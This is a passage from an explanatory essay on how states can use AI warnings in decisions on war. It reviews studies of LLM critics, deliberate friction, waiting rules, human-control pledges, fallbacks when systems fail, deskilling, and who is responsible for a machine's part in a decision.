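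However, the improvement came mainly on cases that resembled the training data. People most needed help on unfamiliar cases, and a crisis is more like those. Participants who talked with the most useful critic made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A ministry that chose a critic by how much officials liked it might therefore reject the most useful one.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and a problem closer to the one a divided government faces. In 138 groups of three strangers, each member knew some facts about three job candidates that the others didn't, and the group had to combine them to find the best candidate. Border officials could be in the same position if the economist knows about the collapsed bridge and only the analyst knows that the trains don't stop. The model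 was not given these facts, but it summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when the group agreed too early.

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%) without the model. With it, they did so in 26 of 46 (57%), whether it addressed the whole group or each member privately. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28. The researchers did not test the three kinds of help separately, so the devil's advocacy may have contributed little. The measure also required unanimity, which the model increased. Even when the model addressed the whole group, groups shared on average only 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate.

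Differences in rank complicate the use of devil's advocates. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with one junior and three senior members. When a model regularly produced its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and members' satisfaction improved. In another version, the junior could privately send an objection to the model, which reworded it and posted it as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said the model's objections had made dissent less lonely. However, the model seemed to have little effect on decisions, and another junior doubted that it was worth the effort.

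In a decision on war, disguising a person's objection as a machine's also hides that person's expertise. If the harvest economist's doubt appears among a dozen AI-generated ones, the cabinet can't tell that it comes from someone who knows the harvest.

### Does a machine critic add evidence?

Under Bayes' rule, the fact that someone objects to a warning is evidence against it only if they object to false warnings more often than to true ones. Suppose the cabinet puts the probability of an attack at 60%, and an experienced adviser objects. In the past, she has objected to 60% of false warnings and 20% of true ones. Her objection is therefore a third as likely if the attack is real as if it isn't, so the odds of an attack fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and the probability to 33%. A devil's advocate, or a model instructed to disagree, would object to every warning, true or false. The fact that it objects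 has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 60%.

The critic can still point to valuable evidence. If a model suggests checking the harvest statistics and they show a record crop, those statistics are evidence, because they might have shown the opposite. The cabinet learns nothing about these trains from a persuasive argument that trains can carry many things. A fluent critic can also persuade the cabinet to dismiss a correct warning, and a model trained on the same material as the one it criticises may share its mistakes.

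Research on debate between models supports this distinction. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could read the story and give the judges evidence from it, using quotations that a program had verified.

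Debate helps less when models only exchange opinions on a question that all of them can already see. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that most of the improvement credited to such debates came from taking a majority vote among the models. Under the assumptions of its mathematical model, another round of discussion does not change the expected chance of a right answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate sometimes made answers worse, because models often gave up correct answers to agree with others. Telling one model to criticise can help on some tasks. *DEBATE* (2024) reported that doing so improved automatic scoring of written text, but judging a summary is very different from judging an adversary's intentions.

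### What a challenger needs to see

A person challenging an AI warning first needs the original images and intercepts, the time of each event, and the question that officials put to the software. Erskine and Jenny Davis warn in Erskine's collection that people can't audit every step inside a machine-learning model. A challenger can still remove one input and run the software again. If the probability of attack falls from 85% to 30% without the rail data, she knows that the warning depends on that data and that the next satellite pass should follow the trains. The ministry has to secure this access in its contract with the supplier. In the same collection, Deeks recommends contracts that give a defence department good visibility of a system's data, training and limitations.

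She also needs to see the uncertainty behind the 85%, including the software's assumed base rate, how much its answer varies between runs and how reliable the sources are. She should see other explanations for the trains and the option of waiting, too.

The record of past errors should list false alarms and missed events separately, and note the conditions in which each happened. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to the collection, recommends regular red-team exercises to find blind spots that AI creates in a military organisation. These exercises could reveal errors to add to the record before a real crisis does. Challengers should record their own errors in the same way. If a red team has objected to 30 warnings and 25 proved false, a prime minister has reason to listen to its next objection, provided she also knows how many true warnings it disputed and how many false ones it failed to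 dispute.

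## What does deliberately slowing a decision gain and cost?

Red teams need time to trace a warning to its sources, and their report is useless if the cabinet has already acted. Deliberate friction is a step that an organisation adds on purpose to slow a decision or make it harder to take without thought. It can act in five places:

| Where it acts | Example in the border case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
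| On the user | The analyst records her own view of the trains before she sees the software's | She may cling to a wrong first view |
| On the interface | The screen shows images and train counts but no recommendation | She loses advice that is often right |
| On authority | A second minister or the parliament must consent to force | Secrecy and surprise |
| On time | The cabinet may not order a strike before the next satellite pass | Extra losses if the attack is real |
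| On permitted use | An AI warning may send people to shelters but can't be the basis for a strike | The state may respond too weakly to a true warning |

### Judging before seeing the advice

Medicine and aviation used cognitive forcing, the practice of making people stop and think, long before AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

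Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to advice from AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

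When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing groups. Forcing also raised the share of correct answers on those questions from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI got 49% of them right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all questions, the groups with and without forcing did about equally well (57% and 56%), which implies that forcing made people slightly worse at using the AI when it was right. Whether a ministry should accept that trade-off depends on how much worse a needless war would be than a late response.

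People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to safety here. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others, and a state can't choose its ministers for that trait.

Making a judgement before seeing a machine's advice protects a decision only if the person keeps to that judgement afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. In one of three cases, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 were right (66%), compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. After the first group saw the wrong assessment, only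 32 gave the right final answer. Only ten adopted the AI's view, while the remaining 32 chose "medium probability", so the bad advice mainly turned correct judgements into vague ones.

The early judgement also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Only 35% of those who judged first were correct in both of the remaining cases, compared with 63% of those who had seen the AI's assessment.

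A ministry could reduce the first problem by sending the cabinet both the analyst's original and revised judgements. If she wrote "harvest, 70%" at nine o'clock and "unclear" at ten, a minister can ask what she learned in between, which may be only that the software disagreed.

The software shouldn't see the analyst's first judgement before it gives its own. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested an AI that explained why a participant's recorded choice was worse than its own suggestion. These participants relied on wrong advice roughly as much as people who saw ordinary explanations without judging first. The paper suggests that a rebuttal of a person's own answer is more persuasive. Any language model that can read the analyst's notes could write such a rebuttal.

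### Showing evidence without a recommendation

A gentler way to slow a decision is to change what the AI shows the user. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended a response, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same algorithm only flagged a feature of the case.

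In the border case, a recommendation would be "strike the assembly areas", and a descriptive flag would be "rail traffic is four times the usual level". An official can ignore the recommendation and still use the flag. But using flags protects a decision only as far as the official's own judgment is sound. The participants in the emergency experiment made unbiased decisions when unaided, whereas the NATO officials Friedman surveyed were badly overconfident without help from a machine.

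Checking also has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An analyst who can open the train images with one click can verify "the trains stop near the tanks" in a minute. If she has to request the images from another agency, she will probably accept the software's answer without checking it.

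### When people stop noticing the friction

Extra clicks and disclaimers are the easiest friction to add, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists both among its remedies, but people easily get used to them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report research on security warnings in which people gradually paid less attention to repeated messages, though changing the messages' appearance slowed this. They also cite brain-imaging evidence that people are more likely to disregard a warning if it interrupts another task. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes findings that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias and that physicians can develop alert fatigue.

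Recent tests of more demanding steps have been disappointing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested software that monitored people's conversations with an AI for manipulation, such as flattery or a hidden preference for a brand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation. Without the software, participants followed the manipulative recommendations 72% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63%, not significantly different from either of the others. The groups were small, so writing may have some effect, but the experiment provides no evidence for adding it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Shrika Vejandla and others, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging the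 risk of psychiatric violence.

The warning worked even though 80% of participants never reported a manipulative message. People can apparently become more careful without being able to say what was wrong. A ministry that judged its safeguards by how many errors analysts reported could therefore overlook a useful safeguard.

These results favour a few short interruptions at important moments over many demanding ones. A daily assessment of rail traffic needs no special step. A sentence containing "attack imminent" might justify a phone call to the person who wrote it, because such sentences should be rare enough that nobody gets used to the call.

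### Who else has to agree?

One way to slow a decision is to require a second person's consent. US missile crews work under a two-person rule, so that no single officer can launch. But the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, so neither the rule nor the locks and codes on the weapons can stop a president who believes a false warning.

When a war begins more slowly, legislatures can question the case for it. In Germany, parliament must normally approve armed deployments abroad in advance, but the government may act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. That exception is sensible, but an on-screen warning of an imminent attack would trigger it.

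A vote to approve force is a check on false confidence only when the people voting can examine the evidence. In March 2003, Britain's House of Commons approved the invasion of Iraq after a long debate based on intelligence that proved wrong. More people had to consent, but they had no better evidence than the government did. In August 2013, the Commons refused to support strikes on Syria after a chemical attack, even though the government's assessment of the attack was largely sound. Memories of Iraq had made many members cautious, though they may have had good reasons to refuse other than the facts of the attack.

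### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

The most famous case of one person withholding consent is that of Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on the Soviet submarine B-59, but it is also one of the hardest to establish. On 27 October 1962, US ships tried to bring B-59 to the surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and was dangerously hot inside. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing its nuclear torpedo, two wanted to, and Arkhipov refused.

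The main witness is Vadim Orlov, who led a signals intelligence team on board and whose account appeared in a Russian book forty years later. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Orlov did not describe a formal vote. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that Savitsky had ordered the torpedo readied. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced and US aircraft had fired near it. He said the captain could have mistaken this for an attack and dived. In one retelling, a signalman stuck in the hatch delayed the dive long enough for Arkhipov to see that the Americans were signalling.

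It is also unclear whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent. He was the chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be travelling on that boat. The case is therefore weak evidence for a three-person rule. It better supports the more modest idea that an angry or exhausted commander benefits from having to speak to a colleague of similar rank before he acts, although even this support depends on memories recorded decades later.

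### When is it worth waiting?

The threshold *F*/(*F* + *M*) allowed a leader only to use force or hold back. Suppose that she has decided the warning is serious enough to justify force, but could wait for the next satellite pass first. Let

- *p* be the probability that the attack is real,
- *r* be the probability that the delay exposes a false alarm, if it is one,
- *F* be the cost of needless force, and
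- *D* be the extra cost of the delay, if the attack is real.

If she acts now, her expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she waits, the false alarm still deceives her with probability 1 − *r*, and a real attack costs her *D*, so her expected loss is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*F* + *pD*.

Waiting is better when its expected loss is lower, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*)*rF* > *pD*.

If *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8 and *F* = 100, acting now has an expected loss of 50. When *D* is 20, waiting has an expected loss of 10 + 10 = 20, so she should wait. When *D* is 100, the expected loss from waiting rises to 10 + 50 = 60, so she should act. The break-even probability is *rF*/(*rF* + *D*), which is 80% when *D* is 20 and 44% when *D* is 100.

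Overconfident software can therefore cut a delay short as well as start a war. If the evidence supports 50% but the software reports 90%, a leader with *D* = 20 will wrongly think that waiting is too risky.

The rule assumes that waiting does no harm if the alarm is false, and that it never makes a real attack look like a false alarm. It also assumes that the leader uses force at the end of the delay if nothing new turns up, and that the neighbour doesn't change its behaviour because she is waiting. Finally, it assumes that *F* and *D* are in the same units, which is hard to achieve when comparing harm to foreign civilians with damage to a state's own air force. As with the earlier threshold, a lower expected loss doesn't make an attack legal.

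A delay is useful only if somebody can learn something during it. If ministers spend an hour watching the same dashboard, *r* is zero and the hour has only costs. In November 1979, direct sensor data let officers reject the false warning within eight minutes. The right length depends on how quickly *r* and *D* grow. With *p* = 0.5 and *F* = 100, made-up values for the border case could look like this:

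| Delay | What officials can learn | *r* | *D* | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Whether the sensors agree | 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 hours | Whether the trains stop near the tanks | 0.8 | 20 | 30 |
| 24 hours | What the harvest records show | 0.9 | 100 | −5 |

A fixed rule such as "always wait a day" would be worse here than acting at once, because the harvest records add little to what the satellite has already shown. A better rule would tie the delay to a named piece of evidence and a deadline.

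After President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and his advisers discussed them secretly for almost a week. On the first day, several advisers favoured an air strike, as Kennedy did for a time, but he chose a naval blockade. During that week, Soviet crews brought missiles closer to readiness, which is the kind of loss *D* represents.

### Forces that can survive a first strike

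*D* includes only the damage that waiting adds, not all the damage that an attack would do. This distinction matters most with nuclear weapons. Retaliation can't stop missiles that are already in the air, so waiting adds mainly the loss of the weapons and commanders that the attack would destroy.

A leader who delays a decision gives up little if enough of her weapons would survive to retaliate. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy calls this second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence, and defines it as the capacity to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, attackers can't eliminate that capability today because they don't know where all of the other side's mobile launchers and submarines are, and their missiles aren't fast and precise enough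 to destroy every silo before it launches.

A country whose missiles are all in known silos might have a *D* of 100. If it also keeps submarines at sea, *D* might be 20. With the other values unchanged, its leader can then wait at any probability below 80%, without better software or a calmer temperament. Conventional forces work in a similar way, but losing aircraft in shelters matters more because they can also help stop an attack under way.

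The same article warns that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s, for instance by helping states find hidden launchers. AI would then raise *D* for the other side while also supplying warnings that required patience. This gives a state a reason to hold back, because an adversary that fears losing its weapons has less time to check whether its own alarms are false.

### The case for speed

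Deliberately slowing a decision has serious critics, because it can leave too little time to respond to an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center points out that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons both shorten the time between detecting a launch and responding. A procedure that takes an hour is no use against an attack that takes fifteen minutes. An adversary that knows the procedure can also plan its attack to finish first.

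A military tradition supports this view. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd taught that a pilot wins by observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than his opponent. Dakota Digital Academy's article describes how this loop spread from pilots to all the US services, and then to government and industry. According to the article, the same thinking appears in a Pentagon plan to link sensors and forces across every service, including links to nuclear command and control.

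Current US policy puts even more weight on speed. In the AI strategy he issued in January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth treats rapid adoption as decisive and judges moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that don't fully do what their users intend. Admiral Cooper gave a similar reason for using AI in the Iran war. Erskine and Miller describe a general sense of urgency in the competition between states, which makes any unilateral delay look like a concession.

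Much of this argument concerns the speed of buying software or of fighting, rather than the speed of deciding whether to start a war. Buying software quickly can still affect that decision, because software that arrives before anyone has tested it will be harder to trust in a crisis. In a dogfight or an air-defence battle, the war has already begun and a pilot who hesitates may die. A cabinet deciding whether to begin a war can often wait, and its state gains nothing by reaching a false conclusion sooner than its neighbour.

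Dakota Digital Academy's article adds that Boyd assumed the person deciding was trustworthy. This was reasonable when each pilot flew his own aircraft, because an enemy who deceived a pilot affected only that aircraft. An enemy who corrupts a network can affect every unit on it. The article accepts that some tasks are so urgent that a state has to automate them despite this risk. Shooting down an incoming missile is a plausible example, and it doesn't require a decision to attack anyone.

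A better argument for speed is that fast analysis leaves more time for thought. In the earlier example of the cancelled railway order, software raised a false alarm because the cancellation was waiting for translation. A program that translated it in a minute would have exposed the mistake. In the waiting rule, faster collection and translation raise *r* for any given delay. A state can want both fast machines for gathering evidence and a slow procedure for committing to force.

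AI's overall effect on crises remains uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that awareness of the risks could make leaders more careful about where they use algorithms, including in early warning, and describes the evidence so far as nascent at best. That possibility deserves some weight, but leaders who are concerned about AI will still need a procedure that gives them time to act on those concerns.

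Supporters of friction tend not to mention that if a state slows only decisions to use force, it becomes more likely to hold back, even when the attack is real. The border state can limit the harm by not slowing defensive steps, so that it can move people into shelters within minutes and still take hours to decide on a strike.

### Zala's limits on warning data

Benjamin Zala, a political scientist at Monash University, would add friction through rules on how states use AI-assisted warnings. His brief in Erskine's collection argues that limiting what states use the data for is key to balancing the benefits and risks of AI in early warning. He would give priority to calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack and to spotting anomalies that help verify arms control agreements. He also thinks pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its retaliatory forces would survive.

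A false alarm does far less harm if it can only cause a submarine to move than if it can prompt a strike. Better survival also lowers *D*, which makes it easier to wait for other evidence.

Zala recommends that governments assess the risks of AI in conventional precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons, as well as in launch orders. These weapons can threaten a nuclear state's ability to retaliate, and he thinks they make deterrence more fragile and signals in a crisis harder to read. He recommends doing the same for early-warning intelligence, including that of allies without nuclear weapons. During a crisis, for example, Australia could send Washington an assessment containing an error from software that no American has tested. Zala also supports regular talks between states, agreed red lines and voluntary moratoriums.

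His limits would be hard to keep. Officers can confine a warning to the submarine fleet on paper, but a president who hears that the submarines are moving will ask why, and once she knows, she can't set the warning aside completely. An adversary may also read the manoeuvres as preparation for an attack. The limits would work better if any proposal to use force also had to rest on evidence that people have confirmed without the AI-assisted data. The president might still remember the warning, but her officials would have to make the case for force without it.

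### Do human-control pledges slow anything?

The United States, Britain and France each committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. These pledges are a form of friction on authority because they require at least one human act between a machine's output and a launch.

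The pledges do rule out a fully automatic response to a false warning, which would be dangerous because it would leave no time for anyone to discover the error, so *r* would be zero. Leaders also give up little by making these pledges, because none has an obvious interest in handing over the decision, and the pledges offer rival states a simple point to agree on.

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are weak protection against a confident false warning, because a president who approves a strike after reading one AI-written page for 40 seconds has still kept human control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war by itself anytime soon, but is making people more likely to start one. If that is right, the pledges guard against the less likely danger. The American, British and French commitments of 2022 go further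 than the agreement between Biden and Xi, because they cover actions critical to informing a decision as well as to carrying it out. But they don't define "critical", and an official who forwards a summary without opening the images could count as the human.

Nuclear pledges also don't cover conventional force, so they wouldn't apply to the strike in the border case. Other states can't easily verify them either. An inspector can count missile silos, but would struggle to find out how much of a president's brief came from software, or whether the officer who approved it had time to disagree.

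Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University, another contributor to Erskine's collection, recommends that humans oversee every critical stage of a nuclear decision and that nuclear states exchange data and do joint safety research. A pledge based on these recommendations could name the stages. It might require a person to examine the original sensor data before anyone reports an attack, a second person to make a judgement without seeing the software's, and the president's brief to state which claims rest on AI alone. States could practise these steps and describe them to one another without revealing how their sensors work.

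## How can a state keep the ability to decide without the system?

If a president's brief shows which claims rest on AI alone, she can disregard them, but she then needs another assessment to replace them. A fallback is a way of deciding, prepared in advance, for when an AI system is absent, degraded or distrusted. It costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Renic, writing in Erskine's collection, thinks a state should accept that inefficiency. He recalls how supply chains with no spare stock broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic, and argues that a decision process also needs slack so that people can improvise when the software can't handle a situation.

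### What a fallback needs

It is harder to notice that a working system has become unreliable than that a system has stopped working. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares this problem with secret codes. A navy can find out that its code has failed because the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, but a government that strikes first because software misread troop movements may never learn whether the other side would have attacked.

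Officials therefore can't wait for proof of an error. They need a trigger, which is a condition they agree on in peacetime and which obliges them to stop relying on the system when it occurs. One trigger could be an update that nobody has tested. Another could be repeated disagreement with a simpler program. Suppose the software and a basic train counter disagree on 5% of peacetime days, and that each day is independent of the others. There are 210 ways to choose four days out of ten, so the chance of exactly four disagreements in ten days is

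210 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.001.

The chance of five or more disagreements adds almost nothing to this figure. A trigger set at four would go off by chance in about one ten-day period in a thousand. A trigger set at two would go off by chance in about one in twelve, and analysts would soon ignore it. Neither setting shows which program is wrong. A neighbour that knew the rule could also run decoy trains to make the state abandon a reliable system, so the trigger should start a check and not count as evidence of peace.

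Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the system. Müller and colleagues want a central way to shut down all use of a malfunctioning language model, but they don't say who should control it. The planner whose strike option depends on the output would be a poor choice. The head of analysis on duty could be allowed to withdraw the system alone but need a colleague's agreement to restore it. This power may still go unused. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that human oversight of AI targeting exists on paper, but that incentives, political pressure and automation bias undermine it. An officer who expects blame for a missed attack, but none for following the software, has little reason to switch it off.

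When an AI system is withdrawn, its users need a reduced mode with fewer functions but known limits, and a way to access the original images and intercepts without the software. If analysts can search the archive only through the supplier's language model, losing the model would also cut off their access to the evidence. Users also need to know how to work without the system.

### Losing one layer on the third night

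Suppose that on the third night of the border crisis a supplier updates the outlier models, which search intercepts and foreign media for anything unusual and normally flag about 40 items a night. By six in the morning they have flagged nothing for five hours. This could mean that the neighbour has gone quiet or that the update broke the models.

The error can spread before anyone investigates. If the threat analysis treats an empty list as "nothing unusual", its estimated probability of an attack might fall from 60% to 35% because of a software fault. If it reuses yesterday's flags instead, the estimate stays high because it is based on old evidence. The head of analysis therefore has to withdraw both the threat analysis and the strategy models that use it to build plans. The detection models don't depend on the other layers, so they can keep counting trains.

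Without the system, analysts have to read the incoming material themselves. If 4,000 items arrive each day and ten analysts can each read 60, they will cover 15% of them. They need a list of what to read first, such as messages from the railway ministry and the border commands. Their own ministry should write this list before a crisis, because one written on the day would reflect whatever officials already feared. Even with the list, the analysts will probably miss an odd phrase in a provincial newspaper that a model could have caught.

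At nine the cabinet receives a shorter brief. It includes reports of tanks near the border and rail traffic at four times the usual level, along with a warning that 85% of the day's material is unread. It contains no overall probability from the software. The planners supply options they prepared in peacetime, including waiting. Ministers can still order people into shelters, but any strike would need evidence examined by a person.

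At noon the supplier reports that it has fixed the fault. The ministry first runs last week's material through the models and compares the new flags with the earlier ones. It then runs the models alongside the analysts for a day before putting their output back in the brief. All this takes time, and if the attack is real, the state may respond later than it would have with a working system. That loss is part of *D* in the waiting rule, so a state whose forces can survive a first strike can adopt a more cautious fallback.

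### Do people lose the skill?

The analysts in this example could still read intercepts for themselves, but evidence from medicine suggests that such ability can decline quickly. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

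The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

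The most obvious explanation is that doctors who had grown used to prompts searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or their patients healthier. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it, which a change in patients or workload could explain but a loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain. The study is a serious warning, but it doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused or whether practice would reverse it.

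Aviation offers more specific evidence about which skills fade. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The equivalent skills in a decision on war would be following a changing situation and noticing when a source's reports no longer make sense.

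The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when people have to take over from an automated system. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. All 228 people on board died. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft, but investigators noted that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

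Some loss of skill is acceptable. Osoba, in Erskine's collection, describes deskilling as the other side of useful specialisation. A ministry gains little from analysts who can count trains by hand if a simple program does it well, but to decide without the system it needs analysts who can judge a source or think of another explanation. Jenny Davis recommends continuing training and assessment for senior officers and intelligence specialists in their own fields, along with basic technical instruction. She considers staff with mainly technical skills inadequate for such decisions.

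Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto and another contributor, adds that a tool can become so much a part of how people think that changing or removing it impairs their thinking. She wants states to monitor such tools continually. By her argument, the third night's update could harm an analyst's work even if the new model were more accurate.

### How far does this evidence apply to war?

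Medicine and aviation are a fair comparison for analysts' daily work, because analysts read images and reports constantly and later events show whether at least some of their judgements were right. A ministry could have analysts complete one routine assessment in five without AI and track how accurate those assessments are. The share is arbitrary, but the practice would give the ministry its own evidence on deskilling and keep analysts familiar with the reduced mode.

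The comparison with doctors is much weaker for ministers. Doctors perform hundreds of colonoscopies a year, and a laboratory usually confirms their findings within days, whereas a minister may never face a decision on war. If she does, nobody may ever know what the alternative would have brought. The Polish researchers needed 1,443 examinations to estimate a six-point fall, and their estimate was still imprecise. A state with one war scare in a decade could not detect a similar decline from real decisions.

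Many ministers take office without ever having questioned an intelligence assessment. The danger for them is never learning this skill, rather than losing it. Exercises can give them some practice and show whether the fallback works.

Armed forces have revived old skills so that they can work without newer systems. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after dropping it in the late 1990s, partly because of concern that an adversary could disrupt satellite navigation. The lessons preserve some knowledge, but a few hours of instruction are too little to train a skilled navigator.

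### Can a state still learn from a mistaken war?

Erskine and Davis are concerned with the ability of a whole state to learn. In their brief for the collection, they argue that embedding AI throughout the decision process would weaken "institutional learning", in which a state reflects on what it did and then changes its rules and habits. They expect four changes:

- New information flows break existing chains of command, and with them the usual procedures for review, at least temporarily.
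- Part of the reason for a past decision stays hidden inside the model.
- Trust in software becomes official practice, for instance when a ministry cuts the time allowed for checking a prediction.
- Models trained on the past lead officials to plan more of what the state has done before.

If the border state strikes because of the grain trains, condemnation from other governments can prompt reform only if the state can work out what went wrong. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war could read the intelligence and question the ministers, and it concluded that peaceful options had remained. An inquiry into the border strike might find only the figure "85%" and a model that the supplier has since replaced. Erskine and Davis warn of "institutional atrophy", which would make a state less responsive to outside censure. If this atrophy spread to many states, the norms against starting wars would weaken.

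They present this as a prediction, without measurements from any government. States also learn badly without AI. US units, for example, hid their nuclear mistakes from superiors. Software could even help an inquiry. If the ministry kept the model and its inputs, investigators could rerun the warning without the rail data, a test they can't run on a minister's memory. Deference written into official rules, as with the Patriot batteries, looks harder to correct.

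### The people between developers and users

Someone has to write such rules and connect the software to its users. Müller and colleagues call the people who do this integrators. Developers build a system and users consult it, while integrators fit it into an existing organisation. Integrators may be project managers, systems engineers, lawyers or specialists in how people use machines, and outsiders rarely notice them when they do their job well.

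Müller and colleagues use a 2025 incident to illustrate what can go wrong without integrators. Senior US officials discussed an imminent military operation in Yemen in a group on Signal, a public messaging app. They accidentally included a journalist because an official's phone had saved the wrong number under a contact's name. The encryption worked as intended, but the officials were holding such discussions on ordinary phones with no check on who had joined, and this caused the failure.

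Integrators are well placed to design a fallback because they know which layers depend on which. Müller and colleagues give the example of a government that adopts an off-the-shelf language model. They suggest that integrators log all inputs and outputs, watch for supplier updates, and build separate software to compare the output with legal and military doctrine. They would also require several people to verify the advice independently before any attack based on it.

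Integrators often lack the power to insist on this. They have to explain the software's limits to politicians and generals, who can overrule or dismiss them, and some are temporary contractors. They may keep quiet about a risk. If they make the system too cumbersome, a minister can use the public version of the same model instead. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend involving integrators before anyone builds the model, treating their work as safety-critical, and requiring regular discussions between them and the users.

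These recommendations form part of a ten-point framework that grew out of work on ethics in mathematics. Müller and colleagues report that people have used the framework in industry, research and teaching, but its application to war is hypothetical. They suggest fitting the weapons used in a first attack with a means of standing down or destroying themselves. That would give a state a last chance to stop a mistaken strike, but it also raises the always/never dilemma again, because an adversary who gained control of the mechanism could stop a justified defence.

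### Who answers for the machine's part?

Integrators can record what a system did, but someone still has to take responsibility for it. Sienknecht argues in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* that an AI system is not a moral agent, and that so many people contribute to its output that no single person seems responsible. She proposes "proxy responsibility", in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor that can't bear it. An AI oversight body would create the conditions for this. According to her brief in Erskine's collection, the body would include experts in law, ethics and technology as well as developers, integrators and decision makers. It would sit within the military's structure and advise on decisions to use force.

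Erskine argues in her own brief that responsibility already lies with political and military leaders, together with the relevant executive and legislative bodies, and that advice from software does not reduce it. The two views are compatible if the oversight body is responsible for the quality of the system and the leaders for the war. Without that division, a leader could blame the body as easily as the machine. The body might also have to judge its own members' work. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator to ensure that experts assess the risks properly, and such a regulator would be more detached from that work.

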